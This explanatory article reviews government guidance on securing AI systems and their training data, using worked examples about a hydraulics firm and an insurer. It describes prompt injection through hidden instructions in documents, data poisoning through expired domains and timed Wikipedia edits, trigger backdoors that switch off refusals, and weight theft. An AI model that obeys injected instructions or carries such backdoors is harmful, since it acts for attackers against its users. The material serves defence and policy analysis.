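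Before deployment, a provider should test the system's security, including by "red teaming", in which testers act as attackers. It should protect the model from direct theft of the weights and from people who try to reconstruct it by asking it many questions. It should also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model file, as soon as training ends. Anyone who receives a copy of the file can recompute the hash, and a different result means the file has changed. This shows tampering after training, but it cannot reveal poisoned data that was already in the training set. Customers should get detailed logs at no extra charge so that they can investigate incidents themselves.

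Once a system is running, the agencies advise the provider to watch its outputs for sudden and gradual changes and to log what users type into it, within the limits of privacy law. These logs help investigators, but the agencies class them as sensitive data because they collect confidential material in one place. The agencies also recommend automatic updates in every product. This is usually good advice for ordinary software, but a new version of a model may answer the same question differently, so a customer's earlier tests may no longer apply. The agencies acknowledge this problem and suggest that providers treat major updates as new versions and let customers try them in advance. They also advise providers to give security researchers permission to look for flaws and report them.

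### Advice for organisations that use AI

*Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* came out on 24 January 2024, for the users whom the November guidelines describe as poorly placed to judge the risks. The Australians had 14 partner agencies, including the NSA, from ten other countries, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). The announcement, Australian Signals Directorate's *New guidance for engaging with artificial intelligence* (2024), describes the document as co-sealed with "the international intelligence community", although some of the partners, such as CISA, are civilian bodies. It says the document is for medium-sized and large organisations, which may run an AI system on their own computers or use one that another company hosts.

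The document covers these main threats:

- Data poisoning. The agencies' example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016 until users taught it to post abuse.
- Manipulated inputs, which include prompt injection and "adversarial examples", inputs with small changes that make a model misjudge them.
- Hallucination, the fluent but false statements of language models.
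- Loss of privacy and intellectual property, for instance when an employee pastes customer records into a chatbot and its provider keeps them or trains on them.
- Model theft through queries. A competitor could put thousands of imaginary customers to an insurer's pricing model and use the quotes to build a close copy.

For many organisations, hallucinations and employee mistakes are probably more frequent problems than poisoning, because they can happen on any working day without an attacker. Poisoning requires someone with a motive and access to the training data.

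The advice consists largely of questions an organisation should ask itself, such as whether it requires multi-factor authentication for staff to reach the system, whether it has backups, whether it could try the system out first, and whether its staff understand what the system cannot do. Other questions are about the supplier, including whether the product is secure by design. A buyer who asks this gives the supplier a commercial reason to follow the November guidelines, and CISA's October paper recommends this kind of pressure under the name "secure by demand". It works best for large customers, because a big AI developer is unlikely to give a tailored answer to a company with forty employees.

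### How the two documents compare

The November guidelines treat AI mainly as an asset to guard. The assets to protect include models, data, prompts, logs and the provider's assessments of what its model can do. The guidelines mention "potentially unsafe capabilities" here as information that would help an attacker, but do not discuss what those capabilities are. In a few places they also treat AI as an unreliable component, advising providers to consider the harm to users and wider society if a part of the system "behaves unexpectedly". The January document gives more space to unreliability. It focuses mostly on protecting the organisation's own information and decisions, and treats the AI system as one possible source of problems with them.

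The November guidelines are mostly about outside attackers, but they also cover data drift, the slow change in real-world data that makes a model less accurate even when no one interferes with it. Neither document is mainly about criminals who use AI as a tool. The November guidelines address that threat in part of a sentence, which says that AI makes new automated attacks possible. They also say that providers should prevent malicious uses of their systems, but don't explain how.

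Providers can change the product but lose little when a customer suffers a breach. Chris Hughes, a security adviser at Endor Labs who also held a CISA fellowship, doubted in Dark Reading's *CISA, NCSC Offer a Road Map, Not Rules* that companies racing to market would accept extra cost and delay that no law required. (He guessed that the guidelines use "should" 51 times, but they use it about 14 times, because most of the recommendations describe a provider who already follows them.) Users have a good reason to protect their data, but they cannot repair a model. They can limit what it can access, check its answers, or buy a different product.

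### What was missing

The most common complaint in November 2023 was that the guidelines were not binding. Hughes contrasted them with the European Union's AI Act, which was still under negotiation, though he conceded that binding rules can burden young companies. Jen Easterly, CISA's director, thought the number of signatures mattered in itself. She told Reuters, in a report carried by Insurance Journal (2023), that this was the first time governments had jointly affirmed that AI was about more than attractive features and speed to market. The British government later drew on the guidelines for a voluntary code of practice, which was followed by a European standard. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* cites the guidelines.

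Other critics found the advice too thin. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called the 20-page document "the barest of outlines", though a useful reminder of the basics. Joseph Thacker, a security researcher at AppOmni, thought the guidance was still vague about practical steps, and Hughes saw little in it for organisations that already had decent security (TechFinitive's *NCSC AI development guidelines fall short, security experts say*). Gharib Gharibi of the privacy company TripleBlind told Techopedia that companies would interpret the guidelines differently without a technical blueprint.

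The guidelines are vague in places. The agencies advise providers to release a system only after "appropriate and effective" security tests but set no pass mark, so two companies could test very differently and both claim to comply. Some vagueness was hard to avoid in advice meant for every kind of machine learning, and the guidelines refer readers to more detailed documents, including the NCSC's principles for machine learning.

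Reuters noted that the guidelines also avoid the questions of which uses of AI are appropriate and how companies gather their training data. The agencies place tests for safety and fairness outside the scope of the guidelines, though they argue that neither safety nor fairness is possible without cyber security. Kevin Surace, an executive at the startup Token, praised the guidelines in SiliconANGLE for addressing bias and helping consumers to identify AI-generated material, but they do neither. The Singaporean agency describes the January document as a summary of "some important threats", so users cannot assume that its list is complete.

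China had signed the Bletchley declaration at the start of that month but was not among the 18 countries. Gharibi thought its absence might limit how widely companies adopted the guidelines.

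## Deploying AI Systems Securely, April 2024

"Deploying AI Systems Securely", the AI Security Center's first publication, expands two of the four stages in the November guidelines, deployment and daily operation, into instructions for IT staff. The NSA intended them for the owners of national security systems and for defense companies that run AI built by someone else, but expected that other organisations could use them too. The instructions suit organisations that keep the model on their own premises or in a private cloud.

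"Deploying AI Systems Securely" excludes firms that only subscribe to a chatbot because they cannot encrypt the weights or inspect the model file, which are both on the provider's computers. The organisations it does cover hold the whole model, so a thief can steal it from them, but they did not train it and know little about what is inside. For design and development, the NSA refers readers to the November guidelines.

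The agencies arrange their advice in three stages. Before the model arrives, the organisation secures the computers and network that will run it. In the second stage, the organisation protects the AI system itself by checking files, securing interfaces, monitoring the model's behaviour and guarding the weights. The last stage, operation and maintenance, includes staff training, outside audits, updates, backups and deletion. Access control comes up in all three, so the order is only a rough guide. For many of the measures, the guidance cites the Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a list of minimum precautions that CISA and NIST recommend to every organisation, whether or not it uses AI.

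The agencies treat AI mostly as an asset to protect, though they also warn that attackers may take over a deployed system for their own ends, and they ask for human oversight of some automated steps. They devote only a few lines to wrong answers that no attacker caused, mainly about testing for accuracy and watching for data drift.

### From purchase to installation

Suppose a company with 400 employees makes hydraulic parts for military vehicles and wants a language model to answer its engineers' questions from manuals, repair reports and confidential drawings. To avoid sending the drawings to an outside service, it licenses a model and runs it on its own servers.

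The company starts by making its head of cybersecurity accountable for the AI system as well, as the agencies recommend. This makes it harder for an engineering team to set up a server that nobody in IT is monitoring.

The company demands in the contract that the developer provide a threat model, a written analysis of who might attack the system, what they would want, how they might get in and which defences would stop them. If the developer warns that the AI model may follow instructions hidden in documents, the company knows to control which documents it reads. The threat model helps the company decide where to put its other defences, though it doesn't block attacks itself. Paying customers are best placed to demand one, since someone who downloads a free model has no contract in which to do so.

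When a model file arrives, staff recompute its hash and compare the result with the one the developer published. This offers little protection if an attacker has broken into the developer's website, because he can replace both the file and the hash. To make such a change detectable, the developer adds a digital signature by signing the hash with a private key that nobody else has. Customers verify the signature with the matching public key. Without the private key, the attacker cannot produce a valid signature for an altered file. The agencies also mention safetensors, a file format that stores only a model's numbers and some labels, whereas some older formats can run hidden code as soon as someone opens the file.

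Like a hash, a signature cannot reveal poisoned data or a backdoor that was in the model before its release. The agencies therefore repeat the November advice to open an outside model in isolation first. The company's staff do this in a "secure development zone", away from the systems the business depends on. A file that tries to contact an outside server can do little damage there. Staff also scan the model for malicious code, using AI-specific scanners "if and when available", which suggests that the agencies did not count on such tools in 2024.

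Scanners of this kind look for code, so they are unlikely to find a backdoor in a model's learned weights. The NSA addressed the risks of outside models again in March 2026, in guidance on the AI supply chain. The guidance covers training data, models, software, hardware and outside services, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*.

### Guarding the weights

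After the inspection, the company moves the model to its working servers and encrypts the stored weights. It keeps the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally and does not export them. A thief who steals a disk or copies a backup gets unreadable data. Under two-person control, an administrator can access the weights only if a second authorised person takes part. This stops a disgruntled employee acting alone or a hacker who has stolen one password.

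Neither measure hides the weights while the model is running, because the processors have to work with the decrypted numbers. An intruder who takes over the server can copy the weights from memory. The agencies therefore also recommend isolating the system by running the model in a sandbox (a closed-off part of the machine), allowing only connections on an approved list through the firewall, and keeping the weights in a "highly restricted zone" of the network.

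The agencies also suggest storing the weights in a hardware security module. Ordinary modules hold cryptographic keys, which are far smaller than a 100-gigabyte file of weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, recommended developing similar devices with an interface for AI. Few companies could therefore have followed the agencies' suggestion at the time.

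The engineers never handle the weights. They send questions through an interface, which should return only what the task requires. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and an interface that returns these probabilities gives an attacker much more information than the text alone. The probabilities help an attacker reconstruct training data, which is called model inversion, so the company's interface returns only text. The NSA lists the advice to limit outputs under protecting the weights, although it protects the training data at least as much.

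A model's text output is still enough to copy much of what it can do. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of sending millions of requests to leading American models for this purpose, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A minimal interface cannot prevent this, because the copier wants the same useful answers as ordinary users. Providers can look for signs of copying, such as accounts that are active around the clock. The hydraulics company faces less risk, because only its own engineers can query the model and a million requests would stand out in its logs.

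How much effort to spend securing weights depends on the model. RAND sees no value in securing individual copies of a model that anyone can download, but the NSA does not make this distinction. If the hydraulics company had chosen a freely available model, two-person control would have kept nothing secret. The weights would need to be kept secret once the company trained the model further on its drawings, because an attacker might recover parts of the drawings from them. Even a freely available model needs protection against tampering, which can make it give wrong answers.

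### An update that fails its tests

Eight months later, the developer sends a new version. The agencies call for a full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security before a new version goes into use, so the company tests it on 500 questions in the development zone. It is faster and more accurate than the old version. But six of its answers give a dangerous pressure limit for one type of valve, and it follows an instruction, hidden in a test report, that the old version ignored. The company had decided beforehand to accept no dangerous errors, so it keeps the old version.

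The company set that limit itself because the agencies, as in their November guidance, do not specify one. They ask only that results be "within acceptable limits".

If the fault had appeared only after installation, the company would have needed a rollback, a quick return to the last version known to work. The agencies recommend keeping an encrypted copy of every release in a tamper-proof archive and storing the keys and hashes separately, so that an intruder cannot get everything in one place. A rollback also removes changes an attacker has made to the model. It cannot undo a repair an engineer has already made on wrong advice, and it does not help if the backdoor was there from the first version.

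### Models as software

The agencies write at the start of the second stage that "models are software" and may have vulnerabilities and malicious code "like all other software". Most of the advice depends on this premise, which CISA's Lai and Spring had defended in 2023.

The premise works well for theft. RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, and only five of them are specific to AI. The others are ordinary computer crime and espionage, such as using stolen passwords, exploiting outdated programs, bribing employees and breaking into buildings. Access control and regular patching close many of these routes. The operating system, the software that controls the graphics processors and the program that loads the model are conventional code, which their makers can repair when someone finds a flaw. But security professionals told Tucker (2026), in *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just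 as Big Tech is embracing it*, that they would be finding and patching holes "forever".

RAND left out data poisoning and most prompt injection because neither is likely to help someone steal a model's weights. Its list is therefore good evidence about theft but no evidence about attacks that change what a model does, and the premise is weaker for those attacks.

A programmer can usually trace a fault in a conventional program to particular lines and rewrite them. The hydraulics company's valve error comes from billions of numbers in the model acting together, and usually nobody can say which ones to change. Further training may remove the error, but the customer then has to repeat the whole evaluation. The NSA's only instruction under "Update and patch regularly" is to test a new version of the model before using it.

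The company should also install a security fix within days for the conventional software that runs the model, but hold back a new model until it has passed its tests. If the developer delivers both in one package, the company has to choose between leaving a known security hole open and deploying a model that may give dangerous advice.

Tests also prove less about a model than about a conventional program. A good score on 500 questions suggests that the model will do well on similar ones, but an attacker looks for inputs the testers did not think of. Conventional programs have this problem too, but their engineers can at least read the code to see how it handles untested cases.

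### Why input checking cannot stop prompt injection

The agencies mention prompt injection once, in brackets, as an example of an attack that "validation and sanitization" of inputs should make less likely. This remedy comes from conventional software. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the British NCSC, one of the agencies behind the April document, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison with conventional software is dangerous.

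SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A badly written website inserts a visitor's text directly into an SQL command, so the visitor can type a command of their own and may be able to read the whole database. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

Language models do not separate instructions from data, because they take in everything as one stream of text and only predict what comes next. David C therefore thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

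Developers can still make an attack harder by marking outside text as data, or by training a model to prioritise its owner's instructions. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, which attackers can evade by rewording, and against products whose makers claim to "stop" prompt injection.

He prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises designers to assume that some injections will succeed and, in line with the November guidelines, to limit what the system can do, using conventional code outside the model. These limits matter most for agents. He also recommends logging failed requests to other software, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early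 ones may reveal the attack.

David C cites a rule that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Suppose a subcontractor of the hydraulics company sends in a repair report with a hidden instruction to copy a confidential drawing into the reply. Under the rule, the model cannot open any drawing that the subcontractor may not see, so the instruction fails. But then an engineer cannot use the model to compare the report with the drawing either, which may be the reason the company bought the model. Where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool.

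The April 2024 advice does not contradict him. The agencies claim only that input checks "reduce the risk", and the sandboxes and access limits they recommend also reduce the damage from a successful injection. However, the agencies do not connect those measures with prompt injection, so a reader who looks up the threat finds only input checking.

David C's argument is about how current language models work, and it would not apply to a future design that really separated instructions from data. No such solution was in sight in March 2026, when Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, called the reliable detection of hostile input an open research problem and judged the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

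### Would the measures stop a state?

Defence companies must defend against foreign intelligence services as well as criminals. RAND's 2024 report, based on interviews with more than 30 experts, helps estimate how much protection the April measures would give. It defines five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the last. The NSA's measures correspond to parts of the first four. The matches in this table are approximate because RAND did not assess the NSA's advice.

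| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | NSA measures that first appear at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, least privilege, multifactor login |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Separate management of encryption keys, outside security tests |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by more than one person, interfaces that make weights hard to copy |
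| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, protection against signals that equipment leaks |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | None |

Level 4 requires everything from the lower levels, plus guards, four independent layers of defence and hardware limits on how fast data can leave. "Deploying AI Systems Securely" does not mention guards or staff vetting, and recommends hardware protection for the weights only "as feasible". A company that followed all its advice would have a few level 4 measures but would not fully meet level 3. That may stop many criminals, but RAND's experts would not expect it to stop a determined state.

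The two publications share some wording. The NSA writes that "defenses need to be diverse and comprehensive", and RAND writes that they "need to be varied and comprehensive". Both also explain the value of weights in nearly the same terms. The NSA does not cite RAND. Either could have influenced the other, since RAND had published an interim report in 2023 and interviewed six government security specialists.

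RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible". The security experts it spoke to disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Outsiders can hardly check these judgements because, according to many of the experts, most operations by such states never become public.

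Later work has made the gap clearer. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for level 3 alone, which are meant to protect against organised crime and insiders. RAND designed them for companies to introduce within six to 12 months. The NSA's advice for high-threat environments takes up 11 pages, including the list of works cited.

For level 5, Thiergart and colleagues imagine an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for several years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft standard calls for a network with no outside connections, shielded buildings, separate enclosures for the weights, and a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclosure. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the connection carries one megabyte a second, copying them takes 23 days, during which someone may notice. The hydraulics company's 100-gigabyte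 model could be copied in a little over a day, so this defence suits very large models best. RAND's experts had disagreed about such limits, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

The task force behind the draft hopes to make level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Current AI chips do not meet level 5's requirements, and their makers' security designs do not cover physical attacks. Companies may also need the government's help, for instance with vetting staff. The House bill of June 2025 would have the NSA study when security needs might require heavy government involvement and provide a plan for highly secure government-run AI systems, according to congress.wiki (2025).

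The hydraulics company is an unlikely target for a billion-dollar operation, but a state that wants the developer's model can look for the customer with the weakest servers instead of attacking the developer. A later RAND report treats weights as easier to protect than research know-how, because a company can keep them in one place. A developer gives up that advantage when it licenses a model to many customers who run their own copies. The April 2024 advice helps each customer protect its copy, but the agencies let customers adapt the measures to their circumstances, and a customer has less to lose from a theft than the developer does.

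## AI Data Security, May 2025

On 22 May 2025, the center released the NSA's *AI Data Security*, an information sheet on securing the data that organisations use to train and run AI systems. The center's April 2024 guidance had mostly covered the model and the computers around it, including the protection of the weights. But a model learns from its training data, so someone who can alter that data can change how the model behaves without touching the model itself.

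Six agencies wrote the sheet: the NSA, CISA, the FBI, and the Australian, British and New Zealand cyber centres. The Canadian centre signed the April 2024 guidance but is not an author of this sheet, and the NSA (2025) gave no reason in its announcement.

The agencies address organisations that already use AI in their daily work, such as defense companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* "encouraged" them to adopt the practices. But only people who compile public datasets, run Wikipedia or develop large models can carry out much of the advice. The intended readers can do little about that part except choose careful suppliers.

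### Six stages and ten practices

The agencies take their life cycle from NIST's framework for managing AI risks and assign three data risks to its stages: supply chain risk, poisoning and data drift. Supply chain risk arises because data from outside may be faulty, or someone may have tampered with it before it arrived. Data drift is a change over time in the data a working system receives.

| Stage | Main tasks for data security | Risks |
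|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Plan security and privacy from the start, analyse threats | Supply chain |
| Collect and process data | Check origin and integrity, collect no more than necessary, control access | Supply chain, poisoning |
| Build and use the model | Protect data and training computers from tampering, check quality | Supply chain, poisoning |
| Verify and validate | Test the model, including with simulated attacks | Supply chain, poisoning |
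| Deploy and use | Restrict access, secure interfaces, watch for odd behaviour | All three |
| Operate and monitor | Reassess risks, audit, prepare for incidents, delete data securely | All three |

The agencies want testing repeated after the fourth stage, whenever new data or user feedback enters the model. If an insurer's claims model learns from clerks' corrections, the insurer has to protect and check those corrections as carefully as the original training data.

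The ten practices are:

1. Use reliable sources and record where data came from.
2. Use hashes to detect changes in storage and transit.
3. Sign the original data and every revision.
4. Process data on trusted computers, with zero trust and secure enclaves (isolated areas for sensitive computations).
5. Classify data by sensitivity and restrict access accordingly.
6. Encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing.
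7. Store data on devices that meet federal cryptographic standards.
8. Use privacy-preserving techniques where their computing cost allows.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Keep reassessing the risks.

These practices "are not specific to AI", according to *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. A bank could apply nearly all of them to an ordinary customer database.

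Under the fifth practice, a model's output should generally have the same classification as its input. This rule is simple and safe, but it means that even a harmless summary of a secret file starts out secret. The eighth practice includes differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the result hardly depends on any one person's record. More noise makes membership inference harder but also makes the model less accurate. Another technique, federated learning, lets several hospitals train a shared model while each keeps its patient records to itself. The agencies do not mention that this can also help an attacker poison the model, because no hospital can inspect the others' data.

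### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

Suppose the insurer wants to train its model on 200,000 old claims. It can hash and sign them as a developer would a model file. A SHA-256 hash, for example, is a number of 256 binary digits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single payment from $900 to $9,000 produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

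The insurer computes the hash when it receives the claims and again before training. If the two hashes differ, the insurer knows that something has changed, but not what changed or who changed it.

The analyst responsible for the data signs the hash with her private key, and colleagues check the signature with her public key, so an intruder cannot replace both the file and its hash unnoticed. A certificate authority, an organisation that verifies identities, confirms that the public key is hers. The agencies recommend that whoever revises the data sign the new version. They also recommend signature methods that can withstand quantum computers, since a powerful enough one could work out private keys from the public keys in common use today.

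A provenance record is the history of the data. The agencies recommend keeping it in a signed, append-only ledger, where people can add entries but not alter old ones. The insurer's first entry might contain the source, date and hash of the 200,000 claims. The next might record that the analyst removed 1,200 duplicates, with the new hash and her signature. In a common design, each entry also contains the hash of the one before it, so rewriting an old entry breaks the link to the next. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the agencies advise aborting the run and auditing the whole database. After an attack, staff can also use the ledger to trace a bad batch and find every model trained on it.

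A valid signature proves only that someone with a particular key signed exactly this data. The data may still be false, and the signer may not have read them, may have been dishonest or may have had her key stolen. If a fraud ring submits several hundred invented claims through the insurer's normal claims process, they pass every check. Their recorded source is correct, nobody altered them afterwards, and the analyst signed them in good faith.

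### Buying expired web domains

The agencies take their main examples of poisoning from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). The paper examines how an attacker could get poisoned data into a training set, while hundreds of earlier papers had studied what such data does to a model.

Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the compilers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images. Some of the domains expire, and anyone can buy them and put a different picture at the old address. The researchers call this split-view poisoning because later users get a different picture from the one the compiler saw. The attacker cannot change the captions, because they are in the published list.

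In May and August 2022, the team looked up the domains in ten datasets to see which had expired, then checked which of those were for sale. It calculated that an attacker with $60 could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). COYO-700M was already vulnerable when it was released, because its compilers had spent nearly a year collecting it and some domains had lapsed by then.

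The attack works only on people who download the images after the attacker buys the domain. To find out whether anyone still downloaded them, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, logged the requests, and answered each with an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The researchers tested the effect on their own computers by training an image model on a copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of attempts, and it made a safety filter label a chosen picture as obscene in more than 90%.

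For this test, the team picked images with suitable captions on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. The NSA's statement that effective techniques can cost as little as $60 is therefore slightly too strong. Sixty dollars buys control over a share of the data that earlier studies had found to be enough for an attack, but the team did not test an attack on that budget.

The study is good evidence that the attack was feasible in 2022, but the researchers looked for real attacks of this kind and found none. The closest case was a domain whose new owner served advertisements in place of the pictures.

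Hashes work well here because the dataset's compiler saw the original images. The compiler publishes a hash of each image, and the user discards any download whose hash does not match. Six of the datasets added hashes after the researchers warned their maintainers.

The agencies recommend the same hash check but don't mention how much data it can discard. The researchers had the original files of a 2018 dataset with 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have rejected 62% of the surviving images, even though websites often resize or recompress images for harmless reasons. "Perceptual" hashes tolerate such small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image whose perceptual hash matches the original's.

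### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Developers generally train on official snapshots of Wikipedia, which the site makes twice a month. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time will probably not reach a training set. But an edit that is online when Wikipedia copies the page stays in the snapshot, even if an editor removes it five minutes later. Carlini's team uses the term frontrunning for attacks timed to get an edit into a snapshot.

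The timing is predictable because the software copies articles in a fixed order and at a nearly constant speed. If it copied an article five hours into the last snapshot, it will copy that article about five hours into the next. The researchers estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour. About 32% of the malicious edits that editors eventually undid had stayed online for longer than that.

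The team combined the timing errors with the editors' speed and estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would get into an English snapshot. The figure was higher for most of the other languages it studied, with a median of 8.2%. The team worked from 18 months of edit history and made no edits itself. It expected bans and editing limits to prevent an attack on that scale, though an attacker could try repeatedly on a few chosen articles. The agencies repeat the 6.5% figure without these qualifications.

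A hash does not help here because the official copy is already poisoned, and its hash would match the poisoned version. Wikipedia could instead copy articles in random order, or hold each copy back while trusted editors correct it. The researchers calculated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Waiting works only for edits that a human reader recognises as malicious.

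General web crawls have neither a trusted original nor editors. The agencies suggest trusting a caption only if it appears with the same picture on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. This also discards true information that appears in only one place, such as a small manufacturer's description of its own product. The agencies advise organisations that cannot check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now.

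### How many poisoned documents are enough?

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the data, which made attacks on large language models seem impractical, because a fixed percentage of a growing dataset soon becomes too many documents for an attacker to plant.

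The team tried to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appears. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (learned numbers) from scratch. Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter, and the team mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random. They repeated runs and varied the amount of clean text in some, training 72 models in total.

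The researchers then compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is low for predictable text and high for gibberish, and an increase of 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

The result also held for other backdoors. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, a trigger that switched the output from English to German again depended on the number of poisoned examples. So did a backdoor in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. There the team taught a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. It fitted a formula to the success rate S, where n is the total number of training examples and b the number of poisoned ones:

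S = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

For an 80% success rate, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000, and about 34 out of 100,000. The attacker needs only about four more examples when there is a hundred times more data. The researchers warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

The researchers did not show that such a backdoor would survive in a finished product. Their largest model was small by current standards, and gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. Backdoors also weakened when they trained the models further. In one test, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly reduced the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training almost eliminated it in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But the researchers knew what to correct, and a real developer might not. They also cite earlier work in which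 backdoors survived safety training, especially in larger models.

### What a fixed number means for the advice

The poisoned documents in the main experiment averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with an attack that needs 0.1% of the training data, the share an earlier study used.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
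| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Documents needed at 0.1% | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |
| Documents that were enough | 250 | 250 |
| Their share of the tokens | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

One recommendation in the May 2025 sheet looks doubtful in light of the study by Souly and colleagues, which came out five months later. The agencies recommend adding clean training data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples until the model "forgets" them, an idea the NSA (2025) takes from an online guide by the software security project OWASP. But when Souly and colleagues trained their two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, 250 poisoned documents were enough each time, which suggests that diluting them with clean data doesn't reduce the danger. The agencies limit their advice to cases with few poisoned examples, but 250 among millions surely qualifies.

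Adding more web text could even help the attacker. If one web document in a million contains the same poison, a dataset of 100 million documents contains about 100 poisoned ones, which were too few for the attack to work in the experiment, while a dataset of 250 million contains about 250, which were enough.

Clean data counters poisoning better when it comes after the poisoned data. When the team put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the attack's success declined much more slowly during further training on ordinary text. Developers might therefore benefit from saving their most carefully checked data for the end of training.

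Spot checks become almost useless for finding so few poisoned documents. If the average web document has 1,000 tokens, the largest model was trained on about 260 million documents. An auditor who reads 10,000 of them at random has about a 1% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. The auditor would have to read about 3.1 million for a 95% chance.

The agencies' advice to filter data automatically before training holds up better. If a filter removes 99% of the poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant 25,000 to get 250 through, which takes more work and is easier to notice. Filters can probably catch random gibberish easily, but a fluent document that teaches a model one false fact about one product is much harder to catch.

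"AI Data Security" also recommends letting several different models vote, so that one poisoned model does not decide the result. This helps only if the models were trained on different data, because models trained on the same web crawl may all have the same backdoor.

### Can anyone certify that data are clean?

The NSA wants buyers of datasets and models to consider requiring suppliers to formally certify that their systems are free from "known compromised data". It says the people who compile datasets should also certify, as far as they are able, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it.

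A supplier can feasibly certify that its dataset contains no known compromised data, because a computer can check billions of entries against lists of bad files and hijacked domains. But the word "known" makes the promise weak. A supplier that has never looked for poisoned data can sign honestly, while a more careful competitor may find some and have to explain it.

Compilers cannot keep their broader promise at web scale. If staff spent one minute on each of 260 million documents, the work would take more than 2,000 people a full year, and they would still miss a backdoor that looks like ordinary text. Excluding inaccurate material is even harder than excluding malicious material, because large collections of web text contain outdated prices, honest mistakes and contradictory opinions, and a language model has to learn from some of these to understand how people write.

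The agencies partly concede this. They call the filtering of data for large models "a best-effort endeavor" and say that nobody can yet prescribe exact methods. They also suggest that suppliers describe how they filter their data and provide test results, which is a more useful kind of certificate. A developer could, for instance, hide 1,000 harmless test documents in its raw data and report how many its filter caught. Buyers could compare these results between suppliers, though a good score would be weak evidence that the filter catches kinds of poison the developer had not thought of.

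Buyers who only license a finished model depend most on certificates. They may also inherit the effects of poisoned data from an older model that their supplier used to build its own.

### Data drift

A model can also become less accurate without any attack. Suppose the insurer's model flags every bumper repair above $1,500 as suspicious. When the insurer trained it, honest bills averaged $1,000, with a standard deviation of $300. If the bills follow a bell curve, the model wrongly flags 48 of every 1,000 honest customers.

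Garages then raise their prices by 1% a month, and the spread of the bills grows in proportion. After one year the model flags 135 of every 1,000 honest customers, and after two years it flags 273. These errors occur because the model still applies the old prices, not because anyone has changed the model or falsified a bill.

Suppose instead that prices stay the same, but a fraud ring has poisoned the training data with fake claims from one garage. The new model may still flag 48 of every 1,000 honest customers while approving almost anything from that garage. The insurer can detect the drift from its overall error rate, but it can't detect this attack that way.

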